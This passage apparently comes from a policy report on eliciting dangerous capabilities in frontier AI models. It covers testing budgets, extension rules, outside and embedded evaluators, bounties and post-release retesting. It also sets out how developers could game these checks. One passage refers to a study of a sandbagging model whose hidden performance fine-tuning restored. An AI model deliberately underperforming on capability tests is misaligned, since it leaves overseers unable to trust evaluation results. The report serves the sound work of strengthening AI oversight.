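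The floor also has to be updated as models improve and tokens get cheaper. One way is to make it a percentage, such as Anthropic's old figure of 1%. If that meant 1% of the computation used in training, a model whose training computation cost $500 million would require $5 million of elicitation, enough for 37 campaigns at the specimen plan's price of $134,000 each.

A developer could shrink that amount by changing what it counts as training. If the final run took only 40% of the computation and the developer counted only that run, the floor would drop to $2 million, or about 15 campaigns. The developer could also count routine benchmark runs as elicitation. Any such rule needs to define what counts as training and as elicitation, and it needs an outsider who can check both against the company's usage records.

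### Extending the test while scores rise

An automatic extension gives testers one less chance to stop when it suits them. The evidence for extending tests comes mostly from AISI and Irregular, which found that performance on hacking tasks rose with effort. OpenAI's second round of tests on Astra also turned a possible Critical rating into a definite one. But OpenAI chose to continue after an alarming result, and an extension rule has to work when early results look reassuring.

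A team could avoid triggering the specimen plan's search extension, without falsifying any scores, by saving its weakest ideas for last. The curve would then look flat, and the log would show that the team had tried all 150 set-ups.

The direct cost of an extension is small. Seventy-five more set-ups would use about $15,000 of tokens, and 80 more hours of labour at $100 an hour would cost $8,000. Delaying a major release by two weeks could cost far more, which gives the developer a reason to flatten the curve. As a safeguard, an outside reviewer could supply some of the last 50 set-ups, including whatever worked best on the previous model.

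### An outside team that tries to beat the result

METR's signed statement that another team is unlikely to do much better becomes more credible if another team tries. If each team would detect the capability 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, both miss it 9% of the time, compared with 30% for one team. If the second team has so little time or access that it would detect the capability 20% of the time, both miss it 24% of the time, and the company can still advertise that outsiders checked its work.

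Outside teams often get little time. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The EU code gives 20 business days as an example, which is roughly four times as long. Charnock and colleagues argue that with more time and deeper access, testers would miss fewer capabilities, and would also raise fewer false alarms because they could rerun doubtful results.

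The methods the second team can use depend on its access to the model. Charnock and colleagues distinguish black-box access, in which outsiders can only send prompts and read the output, from white-box access, which also lets them fine-tune the model and examine its internal activity. A team with black-box access couldn't have used the fine-tuning that restored a sandbagging model's performance in Taylor and colleagues' study. Companies worry that deeper access could expose trade secrets, but Charnock and colleagues think most of the risk can be managed with controlled interfaces and the legal agreements that auditors sign in other industries.

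The European Commission's code requires independent outside evaluations, with two exceptions. A developer doesn't need them if its model is similar to one already judged safe, or if the developer searches early and can't find a qualified evaluator. One example of such a search is a public call open for 20 business days. A developer that finds no evaluator has to allow for the extra uncertainty, but it could have written its call so narrowly that few people qualified.

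Outside evaluators also need freedom to publish. All 12 companies in the December 2025 ratings scored zero on promising not to interfere with outside findings, and none scored above 25% on letting third parties vet the testing plan. Even if a developer has no formal veto over publication, an evaluator that depends on it for access to its next model has a reason to soften its criticism of the current one.

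Some recent arrangements address these problems in neighbouring areas. In November 2026, OpenAI began letting four organisations assess its alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes the rules for disputes, conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication. Anthropic's policy bars outside reviewers with a financial interest in the company, and asks for reviewers whose income doesn't depend entirely on AI developers. Those reviewers comment on Anthropic's reports but don't have to run their own search. Anthropic's separate annual review checks "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so a reviewer of that kind could confirm that a team had met a floor without judging the quality of the work.

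The Frontier Model Forum also recommends separating the people who assess a model from those who develop it. This is cheaper than hiring outsiders and should reduce pressure from colleagues, but both groups still work for the company that wants to release the model.

### Paying people to beat the result

A reward could attract people the developer would never have thought to hire. The nearest evidence comes from tests of safeguards, for which Anthropic has run bounty programmes with hundreds of participants. In October 2026 the company reported in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that its automated system had met the goal of at least matching them. Getting past a filter is a different task from raising a model's score, so a capability bounty might not work as well.

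The prize has to be large enough to justify the effort. If a serious attempt costs $134,000 and has a 20% chance of success, a challenger needs a prize of $670,000 to break even. A developer could offer $20,000, receive no successful entries, and present this as proof that its result was sound. An unclaimed prize is weak evidence unless the developer publishes how many people tried, how long they spent and what access they had.

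Developers could also define success so strictly that few entries would qualify. Challengers could cheat, for instance by exploiting a scoring fault, and a member of the original team could hold back a good prompt and pass it to a friend who enters. Someone independent would have to judge the entries, and anyone who worked on the first search, or is close to someone who did, should be ineligible.

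Before release, a bounty that gave hundreds of strangers a version of the model that seldom refuses would create some of the danger the test is meant to prevent. Vetting the challengers would reduce the risk but also their variety, which is the main attraction of a bounty. Harmless proxy tasks would let more people take part.

### Checking null results after release

Outsiders can eventually compare a developer's null results with what people get its models to do. If later work, such as the better scaffolds for o1-preview, keeps overturning those results, readers have reason to doubt the next one, however many hours of testing the developer reports.

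The European Commission's code contains several parts of such a check. Developers must state in advance what would undermine their case for release, and update their report if it happens. Reasons for an update include new tools, more computation per answer and better evaluation methods. Developers must usually provide an updated report on their most capable models every six months. The code also lists the "historical accuracy of similar assessments" among the uncertainties to consider, which gives regulators a reason to track how accurate past assessments were.

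A short record would prove little. If a company had reported ten null results and nobody had overturned any, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26%, at the 95% confidence level. The record also depends on outsiders checking the results. A company could retire each model before outsiders had studied it, refuse to let them use the original version, or argue that a model with a new scaffold is a different system.

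Regulators could pay for retests and choose at random which results to check. Developers would then have to keep old model versions available to approved testers. The testers should first repeat the original procedure, then spend the same effort on newer methods. Otherwise, nobody could tell whether the first team had searched badly or the methods had improved. A team shouldn't be held responsible for not using a technique that didn't exist when it ran the test. If the testers find the capability with methods that were available at the time, the regulator could require a larger minimum testing budget for that company's next model and let someone else write the plan.
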